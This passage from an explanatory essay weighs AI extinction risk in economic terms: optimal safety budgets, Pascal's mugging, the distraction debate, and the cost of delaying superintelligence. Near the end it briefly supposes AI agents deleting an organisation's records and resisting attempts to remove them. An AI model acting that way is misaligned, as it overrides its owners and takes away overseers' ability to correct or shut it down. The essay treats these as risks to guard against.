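| 2% | 22.3% | 23.2% | 16.3% |

More effective measures don't always justify a bigger budget, because they may remove most of the danger for less money. It matters more that the best budget in the middle column is zero when the risk is below about 0.24 per cent. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the risk by 2100 at 0.38 per cent and AI experts put it at 3 per cent, which come to about 0.05 and 0.4 per cent a decade if spread evenly. On Jones's assumptions, a society should spend nothing if it accepts the superforecasters' estimate, and about 5 per cent of national output if it accepts the experts'.

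This result depends heavily on his guess about effectiveness. Under the middle column's assumptions, the first $1 billion of American spending would remove only about 1/80,000 of the risk. A few cheap measures, such as testing systems before release, may well remove more risk per dollar, and they would be worth funding even if the risk were much lower. Later billions might remove less, since the field has so few people to spend them.

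Jones allows for some of this uncertainty by running the model ten million times with different values, including risks from zero to 2 per cent. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of output. It was zero in about a third of the runs and at least 1 per cent of output in 65 per cent of them. One per cent of American output is nearly $300 billion, while Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, the largest donor in the field, has given $336 million to AI safety research.

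Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach an even higher figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that even with the low probabilities of doom they attribute to Yann LeCun, society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption every year. But that is what people would pay, for ever, to be certain of a safe and extremely rich future, and no one is offering that certainty. The figure is therefore an upper limit on a budget and doesn't show how much a government should spend.

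Both calculations apply a dollar value of life estimated from small risks to a much larger one. Economists mostly estimate that value from the extra pay workers accept for dangers such as a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a year, and people may not value a 1 per cent chance at exactly a hundred times as much. When Jones halves the value, his main result falls to 8.3 per cent. He also points out that in 2020 Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of their output in response to a virus with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent, though he doubts that anyone would call that the ideal amount.

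### Pascal's mugging

Maciej Cegłowski suspects calculations like these are a trick. He writes on Idle Words, "Enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities are the hallmark of AI alarmism." He argues that anyone who includes trillions of future beings in the calculation will find it irrational to work on malaria, war or anything else. He says people living under communism heard the same argument when the authorities told them ordinary comforts had to wait until the world had been put right.

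Philosophers know the problem as Pascal's mugging. Eliezer Yudkowsky invented the example, in which a stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over some money. In Nick Bostrom's dialogue *Pascal's mugging* (2009), the mugger has forgotten his weapon, so he promises a reward instead. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the reward until even a minute chance of it is worth more than Pascal's wallet. Pascal follows expected value strictly, so he has to pay. The mugger in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* only wants a pint of beer, and points out that buying it has some infinitesimal chance of improving the future of humanity.

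Some arguments about AI do have this form. Suppose the chance of extinction is one in a million. Counting only people now alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, as many as malaria causes in five days. Adding 10 trillion future people raises the figure to about 10 million. Adding 10,000 trillion raises it to 10 billion, more than the number of people on Earth, although we have learned nothing new about AI. Nobody can tell a one in a million chance from a one in a billion chance, so the result depends almost entirely on a number the speaker chose.

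That objection doesn't apply to a calculation based on a 1 per cent chance and the 8 billion people alive today. The calculation leaves out future people, and 1 per cent is an ordinary probability. Householders insure against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. A critic can still argue that 1 per cent is far too high, but that is a dispute about evidence, like the one between the superforecasters and the experts.

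The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. This rule lets people dismiss the mugger, but it makes sense only for the total risk. Otherwise, anyone could divide a 1 per cent risk into 10,000 separate scenarios, each with a one in a million chance, and dismiss them one at a time.

Cegłowski's complaint is also partly right about individual donors. A $100 donation changes the risk by far less than one in a million, even if the risk itself is 1 per cent. *Pascal's mugging*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares such causes to voting. One vote almost never decides a national election, but few people consider voting a Pascal's mugging, because many votes together decide something important. The comparison works if the donations together make a difference, so the argument again depends on effectiveness.

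### Whether the worry crowds out present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on risk assessment, discusses this headline at length. The editors assumed that attention to one danger takes attention away from the other.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this assumption on 10,800 people in three online experiments during 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of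 causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter. The third experiment covered all three.

The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than a catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, however, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

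This is good evidence against the idea that a frightening headline makes readers forget everything else. But participants answered straight after reading, and they could rate every danger as serious without having to choose between them, as people setting a budget must. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, notes that the finding doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation.

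The record on funding and law is mixed, but it doesn't show a general loss of interest in AI's present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, months after the public statement on extinction, the foundation gave the group $1.33 million over three years. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current effects. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as the most powerful systems. In 2025 California passed a law on catastrophic risks. It also passed one on companion chatbots, after several teenagers who used them had killed themselves.

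The international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 fits the distraction argument better, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the argument "largely unsupported", though it relies partly on the same evidence from 2023. None of this shows what would have happened if nobody had been talking about extinction. Funding for work on present harms grew, but it might have grown faster.

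Loi and colleagues make a more careful version of the charge. They accept that research on present dangers could help research on future ones, and vice versa, and they say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously. They object to counting extinction as the loss of almost infinitely many future lives, because then no present injustice can ever matter as much, however strong the evidence. They add that the people who use this method have money and political access. Open Philanthropy funded a fellowship that in 2022 placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI.

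Their criticism of the method is right about calculations that depend on future generations, but it doesn't apply to Jones's main result, which leaves those generations out. The story about the senator shows that a donor gained access, but not that other issues lost attention. One of the nine forums the four senators held in 2023 was about doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

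Loi and colleagues also describe a danger that people worried about extinction may undervalue. Human rights violations can weaken democracy, and weak democracies may be unable to cooperate against a global threat. The researchers admit that this needs more research. If they are right, protecting people from abuse today also reduces existential risk, so the two causes compete less than either side believes.

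Distraction is easier to see in an agency's official duties. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that if people define AI safety as preventing catastrophes, research on other harms automatically gets lower priority and experts on those harms are left out of decisions. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its new priorities included fraud and child abuse as well as weapons, so fear of superintelligence was hardly the main reason. But the narrower definition still excluded victims of bias from the agency's work. A government can avoid this by giving a separate agency the staff and budget to work on bias.

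### What a delay would cost

The sums so far leave out what people would lose by slowing down AI development. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that safe and powerful AI could help to prevent other catastrophes, for example by automating the work of guarding against them. To use invented figures, if other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year and a safe superintelligence would halve that chance, each year of delay adds 0.05 percentage points of risk. The delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that.

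Bostrom, who did so much to spread the worry, now makes the strongest case against a long delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a heart patient who will die without a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, whose yearly chance of dying in a rich country is about 0.07 per cent. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average, compared with about 40 now. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises average life expectancy when:

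(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is only the point at which average life expectancy breaks even, and few people would think a government had the right to take that gamble on everyone's behalf. The calculation also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, while almost everyone who wants a delay wants something in between. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best choice in his model is often a delay of up to several years if the initial risk is high and safety research is making progress. He counts only people alive today, and leaves future generations for another paper. The mathematician Olle Häggström still finds the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

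Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent of humanity. If superintelligence would end all death on the day it arrived, a one-year pause in developing it would have to lower the risk of extinction by 0.8 percentage points to save as many people as would die during the pause. For someone who puts the total risk at 1 per cent, the pause would have to remove nearly 80 per cent of it, which is hard to believe, but for someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, removing 8 per cent of it would be enough.

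No medicine could work that fast, because somebody has to test, manufacture and deliver it. If superintelligence prevented one death in ten during its first years, the pause would only have to lower the risk by 0.08 points. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept an even smaller reduction.

When to pause is a separate dispute. Bostrom would move quickly until superintelligence is within reach, then stop briefly before using it fully. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a period of rapid progress and finds that early months of delay are worth the most. By about the sixteenth month, a pause does more harm than good because the systems already in use have become dangerous and there is less future danger for research to prevent. An early month is worth more than twice as much if companies switch the computers they would have used to develop new systems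 to safety research. The advantage of pausing early could reverse if stronger AI makes safety research much more productive, which is one reason to wait, but nobody has measured how much it would help.

### Choosing when the probability is in dispute

As with the minister's $1 billion safety measure, people who disagree about the probability need only agree on which side of a threshold it falls:

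break-even risk = cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × value of the lives at stake)

At Jones's $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3,400 trillion. The costs and effects in the table are invented.

| Measure | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent investigators for AI incidents | $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| A large programme of safety research | $100 billion | 2% | 0.15% |
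| A halt of several years to more powerful systems | $10 trillion | 10% | 3% |

A superforecaster who puts the risk at 0.38 per cent and an AI researcher who puts it at 10 per cent should both support the first two measures, but only the researcher should support the halt. The tournament's experts, at 3 per cent, would be nearly undecided about the halt. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01 per cent would reject all three measures on these grounds.

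That person may still want the investigators for other reasons. A hospital or bank needs to know why an AI agent deleted its records, and a family wrongly accused of fraud needs someone with the power to examine the system that flagged them. Limits on what agents may do without permission, a duty to report serious incidents, and legal protection for employees who speak up would help with both present and future harms. These measures are the easiest to agree on, although each has drawbacks and a badly written rule could do more harm than good.

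A break-even risk shows only that a measure is worth more than it costs, not that it is the best use of the money. Malaria nets are also worth more than they cost, and a government with limited funds may reasonably buy them first if it doubts that the research would work.

A worldwide ban on superintelligence, or a budget of 15 per cent of national output, makes sense only to someone with a high estimate of the risk and some confidence that the measure would work. Governments don't have to settle either question today. They can do what the signers of the July letter asked for and pay now for the tools a pause would need, such as ways to check whether other countries are complying. They can also say in advance what would make them use those tools. For example, if agents successfully resisted attempts to remove them, a halt that had looked too expensive might become justified.
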